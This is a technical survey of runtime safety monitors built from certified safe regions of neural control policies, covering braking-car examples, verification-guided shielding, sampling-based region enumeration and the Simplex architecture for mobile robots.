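# Runtime safety monitors built from certified safe regions of neural policies, and their limits under distribution shift

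## What a certified safe region is and how it becomes a monitor

A neural policy is a neural network that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. On a wheeled robot, it may turn distances from a laser scanner into a command to go forward, left or right. On a four-rotor drone, or quadrotor, it may turn position, attitude and speed into four thrusts. Engineers usually train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and an algorithm adjusts it towards the actions that earn reward. The result is a long list of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how the network will behave in a situation that did not occur in training.

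Engineers can often establish a safety claim before deployment for some of the situations a system may face. The certified region is the set of states or inputs for which they have established the claim, by proof or by sampling. A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. The simplest monitor is a membership test, which checks whether the current state or input lies in the certified region. The alarm triggers an intervention, which can be a corrected action, a stop or a change of controller.

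Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that checks before deployment can fall short for learned components because verification methods do not scale well to large networks and the environment holds uncertainties that developers do not know about in advance. A certified region turns the result of slow offline verification into a condition that a small program can check many times a second during operation.

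### The closed loop

Policy and physical system together form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, write it as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))),

where x(k) is the state at the k-th sensor reading (a list of numbers such as position and speed), π is the policy and f is a model of the physical system. With the policy fixed, the next state depends on the current state alone.

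A claim about a single decision is therefore weaker than a claim about a whole run. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound. The policy also influences which states the system visits. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) formally analyzes how these states shift when a trained network replaces the controller that collected its training data. The shift is bounded if the original controller was stable, but it is not zero, so a region drawn around the old data may be a poor fit for the states visited under the new controller.

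### Four kinds of certified region

An input box sets a lower and an upper bound on each input of the network, and the certificate is a proof that one decision rule holds everywhere in the box. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. The box contains every sensor reading that bounded noise could produce in that situation, and the rule is that "forward" must never be the action with the highest score. A verifier searches the box for an input that breaks the rule. This is the most mature kind of check because it needs no model of the robot's motion, but the proof covers only a single decision.

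A region of attraction is the set of states from which a given controller brings the system back to its target. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, estimated one for a rotary pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. They used optimisation on a model to fit an ellipsoid inside the region. A state x is in the ellipsoid if xᵀPx < 1, where P is a fixed matrix, and checking this took less than half a microsecond on their hardware. The ellipsoid was computed for a backup controller, which is simpler than the neural policy, is trusted, and takes over after an alarm. It contains states from which this controller can still bring the pendulum back upright, whatever the neural policy does.

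A third kind of certified region comes from a barrier function, which assigns every state a number whose sign separates safe from unsafe. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a version in which the number is zero or less on all permitted start states and positive on all unsafe ones. Another condition limits how the number may change from one step to the next, so that a state at or below zero never leads to one above it. The certified region is then a level set, meaning all states where the function is at or below a threshold.

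The fourth kind is a start region verified by sampling. Engineers draw many start states, simulate a run from each and count the failures. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) does this for a quadrotor and a cart that balances a pole. If a thousand independent runs produce no failures, engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent for starts drawn in the same way. An individual start state inside the region may still lead to failure.

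### Forward invariance

A region is forward invariant if the closed loop never leaves it once inside. For a system that moves in discrete steps, it is enough to prove that every state in the region leads to another state in the region, because the same then holds at every later step. Song and colleagues check this condition with α,β-CROWN, a program that proves bounds on the outputs of a neural network. They treat the closed loop as a single function and check whether it maps a box of states into itself.

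Few nonlinear systems have an invariant region shaped like a box, so the method also trains a second, invertible network that transforms the coordinates so that a box fits. It found proven invariant sets for all 45 test systems. If such a set contains no forbidden state, a system that starts inside it will always stay safe, as long as the model of the system is accurate.

Without forward invariance, a passed test guarantees much less. For the robot facing an obstacle, a reading inside the input box shows only that the current decision obeys the rule. The next reading may lie outside the box, and by then the robot may be in a position where every available action is bad. The monitor has to repeat the test at each step, and even passing every time shows only that each decision obeyed its rule. A sampled start region covers a longer period, the length of the simulated run, but gives no reason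 to expect the state to stay in the region during that run.

If a region is proven invariant, meaning that the system cannot leave it, and the system leaves anyway, then some assumption behind the proof has failed.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies a related property that is easy to confuse with this one. A controlled invariant set contains the states from which some permitted action can keep the system within its limits for all future time. The policy may choose a different action, so a monitor built on such a set protects the system only when paired with an intervention that supplies the right one.

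### What a passed or failed test implies

The safety claim follows if the state lies in the region and the certificate's assumptions hold. A membership test checks only the first condition. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates the gap by pointing out that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball "car" and proving it again doesn't make any actual car safer.

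A failed test shows that the safety guarantee no longer applies, but leaves open whether harm is near. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) found that the start set with a theoretical guarantee was much smaller than the set that worked in practice. The experimenters enlarged the guaranteed set in several cases and ran the neural controller 1,000 times in each. Every run stayed safe and reached its target. A monitor that raised an alarm at the edge of the guaranteed set would have interrupted some of those runs unnecessarily.

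### A braking car

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate b. It needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the region to certify consists of all pairs of speed and distance with

v²/(2b) ≤ d.

*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves a collision-avoidance theorem for a simple robot using a condition of this type, which it calls "stoppable". The region is controlled invariant because full braking keeps the car inside it, although a policy that keeps driving will eventually take the car out.

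At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 33 m to stop on a dry road with b = 6 m/s², and 67 m on a wet road with b = 3 m/s². If an obstacle is 50 m away, a monitor built for the dry road raises no alarm because 50 m is more than the 33 m it assumes the car needs. If the road is wet, braking alone can no longer prevent a collision, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on from that moment.

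The two braking values are plausible, if a little low. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) lists friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.4 to 0.5 for wet, which correspond to decelerations of about 7 to 8 m/s² and 4 to 5 m/s². The doubling agrees with *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* in the British Highway Code, which gives stopping distances of at least twice the dry distance in the wet and up to ten times on ice or snow.

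Replacing b = 6 with b = 3 may not be enough, because the formula underestimates stopping distance. In *OSC2Runner*, Gamage and Gamage (2026) simulated emergency stops from 80 km/h with a detailed tyre model. On the wet road, the car's peak deceleration was 3.5 m/s², from which the formula gives a stopping distance of 70.5 m. The simulated car travelled 125.4 m before stopping. They attribute the difference to tyre slip and to an average deceleration well below the peak.

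The monitor also reads the state only at intervals. If it takes a reading every 0.1 s, the car travels 2 m between checks, so the dry-road threshold has to rise from 33 to 35 m. The margin has to be larger if the policy might accelerate between checks. For an acceleration of 3 m/s², the distance formula in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives a margin of 3 m instead of 2. Nesti and colleagues describe the same problem for their pendulum. One wrong command can carry the state out of the recoverable region before the next check, so in principle the monitor should test the predicted next state. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited, their ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never arose in their experiments.

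### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions used for certification and those met in use. The car can meet it in three places.

A policy certified in town traffic may take the car into other states, such as driving on a motorway at 35 m/s, where the stopping distance on a dry road is 102 m. If there is an obstacle 50 m ahead, the membership test correctly fails at once.

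The dynamics may change, as on the wet road. The test uses only speed and distance, so it can detect the change only through its later effects on them. If the car starts to brake at 50 m on the wet road, it leaves the dry-road region after another 33 m, which is impossible for a braking car under the dry-road model. By then it has 17 m left and is still moving at 14 m/s. Comparing the measured deceleration with the assumed 6 m/s² would have revealed the error almost as soon as the car began braking.

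The observations may also be wrong. If the sensor reads 50 m when the obstacle is 30 m away, the test passes because it uses the wrong distance, and the car cannot stop in time even on a dry road. A test on raw inputs, such as camera images, may catch some of these faults, because a corrupted input can fall outside the certified set, but it will miss any corrupted input that falls inside.

So the membership test reliably detects only the first shift, and only if the readings are sound. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) treats a change in the states visited as an effect, which may come from a new set of start states or from changes in the dynamics, the observations, the way the policy is carried out, or the reward. It describes identifying an unknown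 source from the data as an open problem.

For this reason, experiments that test each source separately are more informative. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) first simulated a drone with exactly the same mass and inertia as the model used for the certificate, and all 700 runs stayed inside the certified level set. Separate tests introduced wind of 1.5 m/s and a sensing delay of 60 ms, which break the assumptions about dynamics and observations.

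A check before a run can detect shifts that are already present, but detecting those that begin later requires a monitor that keeps running. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, includes both kinds, with 22 shifts that are fixed before a run and 20 that arise during it.

### False alarms, missed detections and late alarms

A false alarm is an alarm raised while the monitored condition holds, and a missed detection is the absence of an alarm when it fails. Whether a monitor has made either error therefore depends on the condition chosen. At 50 m on the wet road, the dry-road monitor raises no alarm. That is correct for the condition "v²/12 is at most d", which holds, but it is a missed detection for the condition "the car can still stop", which fails. A monitor built for the wet road raises a false alarm about this second condition at 50 m on a dry road, where the car could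 stop with 17 m to spare. Nesti and colleagues regard accepting an unsafe state as by far the more dangerous error, which is an argument for small, cautious regions, although these cause more interruptions.

A monitor also has to raise its alarm while an intervention can still work. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, note that ordinary software can often halt when a property fails and handle the error, but a car cannot undo its motion. If the safety property is to keep at least one foot from other cars, a monitor that checks only that distance will raise its alarm when a collision may already be inevitable. It has to check a much smaller region, from which all future behaviour is still safe. Mitsch and Platzer also prove conditions under which a fallback can restore safety. The monitor can recover from a bad command by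 replacing it before it reaches the motors or brakes. When the physics departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only through its effects, and the recovery result for that case requires the fallback to act from the start of the violation.

The alarm must sound early enough for the car to stop. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models the build-up of braking force with a time constant of 150 ms, which adds about 3 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s. With another 2 m for the distance the car travels between readings, the latest useful alarm is at about 38 m on the dry road and about 72 m on the wet road. A dry-road monitor that includes both margins would still not sound the alarm on the wet road until 38 m.

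## Safe input boxes for navigation policies

Unlike the braking car, a neural policy has no formula for its certified region. The inputs on which it obeys a rule form an irregular set that depends on all its weights, so engineers have to find that set by analysing or sampling the network. Much of this work uses robots that navigate with a few distance sensors, because their policies have few inputs and their rules are easy to write down.

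### The verification query

A verification query consists of a condition on the input and a forbidden output. A verifier searches for an input that meets the condition and makes the network produce the forbidden output. If it finds one, the answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") and the input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the answer is UNSAT, and the network never produces the forbidden output when the condition holds.

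Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such queries for Particle World, a simulated arena in which an agent must reach a target without hitting anything. The network receives eight numbers between 0 and 1: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, the agent's position and the target's position. It outputs a score for each direction. The agent moves in the direction with the highest score, and the length of the step is 0.055 times that score. The forbidden output for "up" is

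"up" has the highest score, and 0.055 × score(up) > distance(up).

If "up" has the highest score, 0.8, the agent moves up 0.044 units and hits an obstacle 0.03 units above it.

Answering one query is an NP-complete problem, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The answer also gives little information about how common violations are, since a network with a counterexample may break the rule in one tiny region or on half of its inputs. A monitor needs the full list of inputs on which the rule holds. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that producing this list is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody expects to find an efficient algorithm for that. Even for networks with only two inputs, the paper's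 exact calculations took more than three hours.

### Sorting boxes by sampling

The same paper introduces ε-ProVe, which replaces proof with sampling. It first adds an output node whose value is zero or more exactly when the network obeys the rule. If score A must be at least as high as score B, for example, the node computes A minus B. The procedure then starts with the whole input domain as a single box:

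1. Draw n random inputs from the box and run the network on each.
2. If the lowest value at the new node is zero or more, no sample broke the rule, and the box counts as safe.
3. If the highest value is below zero, every sample broke the rule, and the box counts as unsafe.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and repeat the procedure on both parts.

The cutting stops at a minimum box size, and boxes that are still mixed at that size stay off the safe list. The best of five methods for choosing cuts places each one where it most clearly separates the samples that obey the rule from those that break it. On one aircraft network, this method gave 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, while cutting along a randomly chosen input gave 22,853 in over four minutes.

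The number of samples follows from a short argument. Suppose that more than a fraction 1 − R of a box's volume breaks the rule. Each random input then obeys it with a probability below R, and all n inputs obey it with a probability below Rⁿ. If a box passes, one can therefore be confident at level 1 − Rⁿ that at most a fraction 1 − R of it is bad. For m boxes at once, the confidence is (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at least α gives

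n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)).

With R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%, a single box needs 1,379 samples. For 10,000 boxes, 1 − α^(1/m) is about 10⁻⁷, so n is ln(10⁻⁷)/ln(0.995), or about 3,200 samples per box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 in their experiments. Doubling the number of boxes adds only about 138 samples per box, and the formula doesn't depend on the size of the network.

A second, much weaker guarantee concerns how much of the safe set the list covers. If the true safe set divides into boxes whose sides are at least k times the minimum length, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k−2)/k)^d of the safe set's volume, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, that is 64 per cent with two inputs but less than 1 per cent with 22.

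In practice, coverage was far better. The largest test used ACAS Xu, a standard verifier benchmark of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For 32 of these networks, each of which breaks a particular rule on some inputs, ε-ProVe returned 601 to 2,875 safe boxes in 4 to 28 seconds, covering between 95 and nearly 100 per cent of the input domain. For a robot navigation policy with 22 inputs, it found 545 boxes covering 64.7 per cent of the domain, compared with a true safe share of 67.6 per cent estimated from a million random samples. Across all the networks tested, the boxes fell short of the true safe share by 1.3 per cent on average.

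The safety guarantee also held in a small exact test. An exact counter checked all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for one two-input network and found violations in two. The violations filled 0.03 per cent of one box and 0.05 per cent of the other, well below the 0.5 per cent that R = 99.5% allows. A box labelled safe by sampling can therefore contain inputs on which the policy takes the forbidden action.

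### Running a shield only where it may be needed

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a safety rule. Corsi and colleagues generate their shields automatically from rules written in a logic that can express statements such as "at every step, no collision".

To find out whether good policies need a shield, the researchers trained more than 250 policies for Particle World and selected the best five. These reached the target in 91 to 97 per cent of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In a separate measurement, collision rates without a shield were between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If these percentages refer to runs, a policy would have a 54 to 81 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so the lack of collisions in the random trials was weak evidence of safety.

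With the shield running at every step, collisions fell to zero. But computation took 31 to 40 times as long as with the policy alone, even though the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. Verification-guided shielding reduces computing time by switching the shield off wherever the policy is known to obey the rules.

ε-ProVe first sorts the input domain into boxes that appear safe and boxes that may not be, which takes four to eight minutes. Marabou, an exact verifier, then tries to prove that the policy obeys the rules on every box that appears safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box moves to the unsafe list. The Marabou step takes 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, and the resulting safe region is certified by proof instead of sampling.

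The unsafe list averages about 60,000 boxes in Particle World. Checking an eight-number input against all of them can take 960,000 comparisons, whereas the policy network needs only 448 multiplications. A clustering step therefore merges unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, but this only means that the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily. Corsi and colleagues also tried rewriting the list as a compact logical formula, but this made the lookup slightly slower, so they left it out of the timed runs.

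During operation, the monitor checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe box. If it does, the shield examines the action. Otherwise the policy acts alone. In Particle World, the shield was active for 29 to 45 per cent of the steps, and computing took 13 to 22 times as long as with the policy alone, down from 31 to 40 times with the full shield. The full shield changed 5 to 11 per cent of actions, which suggests that between one in eight and one in three activations were needed, depending on the policy. The rest were false alarms, because the proposed action already obeyed the rules.

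The time saved also depends on how long the shield takes to run. The Particle World rule compares a step length with a distance, which a program could check directly at every step with almost no computation. The shield in the experiments was slow partly because it encoded 1,000 logical formulas. A region lookup is worthwhile when the rule takes a lot of computation to evaluate or when finding a safe replacement action is slow.

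In the second task, Mapless Navigation, a robot with seven laser distance readings can drive and turn at the same time. Computation took 4.4 to 4.8 times as long with the full shield and 1.5 to 3.6 times as long with the guided version. The guided shield still ran on more than half of the steps for two of the five policies, but on less than 4 per cent for the other three. To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step here. The regions where the shield stays off are therefore certified only by sampling, and the policy may break a rule there with nothing to correct it.

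### Proved polytopes and shorter lists

Marabou proves boxes that another method has proposed. Other methods construct proved regions directly by computing a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given kind of output. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the preimage from inside with polytopes, which are regions bounded by flat faces. On a given box, it replaces each nonlinear step of the network with straight-line bounds and obtains a linear function that never exceeds the network's true output. Wherever this function is zero or more, so is the true output, and those inputs form a polytope on which the rule provably holds. If the polytopes cover too little, PREMAP splits the box and tries again. Random samples guide where it splits, how it tunes the bounds and when it stops, but the proof for each polytope is valid whatever the samples were.

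An exact method needed an average of 131 polytopes and 106 minutes on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, while PREMAP covered 91 per cent of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents a faster version that also handles convolutional networks, which are often used for images. It lists outlier detection as one use of the method.

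Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) return to sampling but aim for shorter lists in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled inputs. Each tree cuts the input domain into boxes, and the method keeps those whose labelled inputs all have the desired output. It then draws fresh samples from any box that holds too few and discards the box if a single one fails. A box drawn around a few good samples tends to contain a larger share of wrong inputs than those samples show. Leaving out the second check raised the share of wrong inputs from 0.3 to about 3.5 per cent on two of three tasks.

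The hardest of their comparisons used Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task, with a target of 90 per cent coverage:

| Method | Certified by | Regions | Preimage covered | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | proof | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | sampling | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | sampling | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before it reached the target. For a monitor, the number of regions matters as much as the coverage, because the lookup has to go through them at every step. RF-ProVe's 136 boxes would make for a fast lookup, and Marabou or a similar verifier could then try to prove each one. That combination would bring back the guarantee that sampling gives up, though some boxes would probably fail and need splitting.

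### Single decisions and shares of volume

Each of these regions certifies a single decision. In Particle World, a run made up of safe decisions is also safe, because the agent moves along one axis by no more than the free distance it has measured. It can't hit anything as long as the obstacles stand still and the sensors are accurate.

Mapless Navigation lacks this property. The robot's laser beams are 30 degrees apart, so at a distance of one metre the gap between neighbouring beams is about half a metre, and a table leg can stand there without affecting any reading. The policy can then satisfy every rule and still drive the robot into the leg. Corsi and colleagues say in an appendix that this is why they cannot guarantee safety in every configuration. In another appendix, they say they typically counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a given margin. A region labelled safe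 may therefore contain inputs for which a wrong action wins narrowly.

The methods also assume that the network's output depends only on the current input. A network with memory can choose different actions for the same reading, depending on earlier inputs, so a box of current inputs is not enough to establish that its actions are safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers such networks.

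When certification relies on sampling, the guarantee concerns the share of a box's volume that is safe, so a box may pass even if 0.5 per cent of its inputs break the rule. If a robot's readings were spread evenly over such a box and it made ten decisions a second, it would break the rule about every 20 seconds. Real readings are not spread evenly, so a robot that follows walls may keep returning to a tiny unsafe part of the box, or it may never go near it. Engineers can convert the bound to another distribution of inputs only if they can put an upper limit on how much more often that distribution produces any given input than even sampling does.

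A region that fills little of a box's volume can also span most of its width in every dimension. In a box with 22 inputs, a smaller box that covers 79 per cent of every side fills only 0.5 per cent of the volume. The sampled guarantee therefore does not confine violations to a corner, and this weakness grows with the number of sensors. A proof avoids both problems because it shows that the box contains no violating inputs.

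### From unsafe regions to a barrier

The lookup in verification-guided shielding reacts only when the input is in an unsafe box. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, use unsafe regions to correct the robot's motion continuously. They record the inputs and actions that lead to collisions during training, write a safety rule by hand for the neighbourhood of each, and run ε-ProVe to list the unsafe regions there. The results feed into a barrier function based on the distance between the robot and any obstacle its sensors detect. At each step, an optimiser finds the smallest change, if any is needed, to the policy's speed and turning rate that satisfies the barrier's condition.

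They tested the barrier in simulation on a small wheeled robot among indoor obstacles and on an aquatic drone exposed to drift and sensor noise. Policies from three training methods all had collisions without the barrier. Adding it eliminated collisions over 100 runs, and the policies also reached their targets more often. On a real wheeled robot, the collision rate fell from 24.9 per cent to zero and the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent, averaged over ten runs. If that means ten runs in total, zero collisions is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent.

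It is also unclear how much the enumerated regions contributed, because the experiments compare each policy with and without the whole barrier layer. A barrier that keeps a fixed distance from detected obstacles might have prevented many of the same collisions. The theory does not guarantee the result either. The regions come from sampling, and the argument that the remaining set is valid for a barrier does not show that the robot always has an action that keeps it inside that set.

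The paper claims that the method carries over to "different, potentially unseen scenarios" because the unsafe regions describe sets of inputs close to a bad input, not places on the training map. This is plausible for familiar situations in a new building, since a nearby wall on the left produces similar readings anywhere. But the search for unsafe regions starts from collisions that occurred in training. If a dangerous combination of readings never came up there, it has no unsafe region, and only the general distance rule protects the robot from it.

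### Trust or alarm outside the analysed domain

Verification-guided shielding has a worse version of the same gap. The monitor switches the shield on if the input lies in an unsafe box. An input outside the analysed domain lies in no box, so the shield would stay off and the policy would act unchecked, even though nobody has verified its behaviour on such inputs. This follows from the algorithm as Corsi and colleagues describe it, but they report no experiment that tests it. In their appendices, they scale all inputs to between 0 and 1 but give no rule for values outside that range.

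Readings can easily fall outside every box. If developers divide each distance by the longest one in the training arena, a robot in a larger hall will get readings above 1. A faulty sensor may return "not a number", a special value that makes every greater-than or less-than comparison false, so it doesn't fall in any box either. If the software cuts readings off at 1, the unfamiliar input looks like an ordinary one, and the lookup gives an answer that may not apply.

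The alternative is to store the safe boxes and run the shield unless the input lies in one of them. Inside the analysed domain, the two designs agree as long as every input is on exactly one list. Outside it, a monitor that stores unsafe boxes lets the policy act, which leads to missed detections wherever the policy breaks the rule. A monitor that stores safe boxes runs the shield on all of these inputs, which leads to false alarms wherever the policy would have obeyed the rule.

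A safe list is harder to shorten than an unsafe one. Merging unsafe boxes only makes the monitor more cautious, but a merged safe box can include unsafe inputs and would need a new proof. PREMAP's polytopes suit a safe list better because they are proved and fairly few. The existing design can also be fixed with little computation by keeping the unsafe list and first checking that every input lies between 0 and 1, which takes 16 comparisons in Particle World. If the check fails, the system can stop, or run the shield if the shield can handle such values. The check won't detect a sensor stuck at a plausible value such as 0.4.

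In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) used a shield that overrides a one-tenth-scale race car's main controller by default. They trained a network to mark out a set of safe states, using enumerated violations as training examples, and then proved that a backup controller keeps a model of the car inside the set. The shield predicts the next state and lets the main controller's steering command through only if that state is in the set. Otherwise the backup controller steers. If the car is predicted to be outside the set already by the time a command takes effect, the car brakes.

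In five simulated runs with a steering delay and disturbances, the car crashed every time with the main controller alone, four times with the backup controller alone, and never with the shield. The main controller was a conventional path follower, not a neural policy, but the shield would work the same way for either. Using the same certificate, a real car then drove around six obstacles on a track that was not used to train the certificate. As with the indoor robot, the new track was a smaller change than it sounds, because the certificate uses only the car's offset and heading relative to its path and the free space on each side. The proof assumes that this space stays constant, which is not true when the car approaches an obstacle.

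Because of this caution, the certified set contained on average only 62 per cent of the states from which the backup controller would have stayed safe, and the shield intervened in 58 per cent of the steps in simulation.

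## Regions of attraction and backup controllers on mobile robots

A safe input box applies to only one network, so engineers have to repeat the analysis whenever they retrain it. In the Simplex architecture, engineers certify a backup controller instead of the network, and the neural policy may act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex consists of a neural policy that normally controls the robot, a simpler backup controller, and a decision module that chooses between them at every step. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The decision module is the runtime monitor. It intervenes by switching controllers, whereas a shield replaces single actions.

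The certified region is defined for the backup controller, as the pendulum's ellipsoid was. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls it the recoverable region R, the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and is forward invariant under the backup controller.

The decision module accepts the policy's action u if the next state, f(x, u), also lies in R, and otherwise gives control to the backup controller. If the system starts in R, it stays safe because the module checks that each accepted action keeps it in R, and backup actions keep it there by definition. This holds for any neural policy, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without certifying anything again.

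The monitor therefore checks whether recovery is still possible, but not whether the policy is choosing the right actions. A rover that drives in circles far from any obstacle never triggers an alarm, since its backup controller could stop it at any time. An alarm may also interrupt a policy that was about to correct itself.

### An ellipsoid from a Lyapunov function

The simplest way to compute such a region uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state an energy-like number. This number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls while the backup controller is running.

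Suppose a robot follows a straight line at 1 m/s. Let y be its distance from the line in metres and θ its heading relative to the line in radians. For small angles, y changes at the rate θ. If the backup controller turns the robot at the rate −y − 2θ, the closed loop is linear: x = (y, θ) changes at the rate Ax, where A has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, −2). For V(x) = xᵀPx, the rate of change is

dV/dt = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

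Engineers choose a negative result, such as AᵀP + PA = −I, where I is the identity matrix, and solve for P. Here this gives

V = 1.5y² + yθ + 0.5θ², with dV/dt = −(y² + θ²).

V always falls, so the robot cannot leave the set where xᵀPx ≤ c. This set is an ellipse with two state variables and an ellipsoid with more. The safety rule determines c. If the robot must stay within 1 m of the line, the largest ellipse that fits has c = 1. A robot 0.7 m from the line and heading back towards it at 0.5 rad (29 degrees) has V = 0.51 and passes the test. A robot at the same distance but heading away at the same angle has V = 1.21 and fails.

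The real region is smaller than this ellipse, which includes headings up to 1.7 rad, where the small-angle approximation is badly wrong. Motor limits shrink the region further, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) includes them when it computes its ellipsoid. If this robot can turn at no more than 0.5 rad/s, the largest ellipse on which the backup controller never commands a faster turn has c = 0.028 and reaches only 17 cm from the line. A differently tuned controller would allow a larger ellipse, but a fixed ellipse has to fit inside the tightest limit in every direction.

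### Switching early enough, and switching back

Like the braking car's monitor, the decision module has to allow for movement between checks, which are one control period apart. Phan and colleagues list three ways to do this: shrink the region by the greatest distance the state can move in one period, simulate the policy's action for one period, or compute every state reachable in that time. Shrinking the region needs the least computation but treats every action as if it were the worst one.

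Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, shrank the region for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. The backup controller steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path. They certified its region by sampling, with 1.19 million simulated runs from 11,907 start states on 100 random paths. From the states they kept, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m. At its top speed of 1 m/s it moves at most 0.05 m in a control period of 0.05 s, so they lowered the threshold to

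0.681 − 0.05 = 0.631 m.

The subtraction accounts for the robot's movement but not its turning. The robot can turn by 0.025 rad in the same period, and this turn also affects how far it will stray.

In simulation on a square track, a deliberately undertrained policy strayed up to 2.75 m by itself and up to 0.94 m with Simplex. The latter is well above the 0.681 m that the sampled runs had suggested. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the track's sharp corners, which their random paths had not covered. The robot stayed within its 1 m limit because of the margin between 0.681 m and 1 m, rather than because of the certificate.

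Control also has to return to the policy at some point. In the original Simplex, the failed controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. If control returns automatically too early, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, and switching between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. A dwell time, the minimum period a controller must stay in charge, prevents this. The delivery robot's dwell time was 12.45 s, the length of the longest sampled recovery. This slowed the robot. On the square track, the fully trained policy's average speed fell from 0.73 to 0.49 m/s with Simplex.

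The rule for returning control to the neural policy can depend on the state instead of elapsed time. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the policy regains control once xᵀPx falls below 0.1, well inside the ellipsoid's limit of 1. When Phan and colleagues' simulated rover is moving at full speed, it brakes if an obstacle is within 0.41 m, and the policy regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The return rule affects how often the controllers alternate and how long the robot drives cautiously. Phan and colleagues point out that it does not affect safety, as long as control never returns in a state that would immediately trigger another switch.

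### Retraining, unverified backups and barriers

Phan and colleagues also trained the policy further while the backup controller was driving. The policy keeps proposing actions without carrying them out, and a training program penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The backup controller took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs and drove for about 71,000 steps in total, each of which allowed one training update. The researchers then tested the policy without Simplex from 1,000 start states. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

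In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to verify the backup controller. At each step, the backup controller proposes a plan that begins with the policy's action and ends in a condition that is safe forever, such as standing still. The decision module checks the plan on a model. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first action. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored. As long as the first stored plan is safe and the checks are correct, the system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty.

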